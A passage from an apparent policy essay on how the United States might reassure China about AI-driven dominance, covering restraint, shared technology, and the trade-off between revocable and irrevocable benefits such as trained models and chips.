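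But Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening an adversary's survival. If China fully believed a promise of such restraint, it could stop worrying about a disarming strike or a forced change of government. It could still expect to lose its allies, its export markets and its position as a great power. To ease that fear, the United States would have to give up part of its advantage.

Sharing the benefits of AI is the most direct way to ease the fear of dominance. Mueller suggests joint development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies. Even a multinational project without China might reassure China's leaders somewhat if they expected America's allies to be a moderating influence. Shared technology could also ease China's fear of disarmament by helping it to hide its submarines. But the same technology might help China to find American submarines, which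 could increase America's fear of disarmament.

Mueller advises that rewards work best when they last a long time and depend on good behaviour, which helps the state giving them to prevent an attack. But a country whose hospitals and factories rely on AI that a rival can switch off is already partly subordinate to that rival. To reduce dominance fear, the leader would do better to share things it could not easily take back, such as trained models, chips that China could run without permission or a permanent share of the profits. The leader would then have less influence over how China used them and would have to trust China somewhat.
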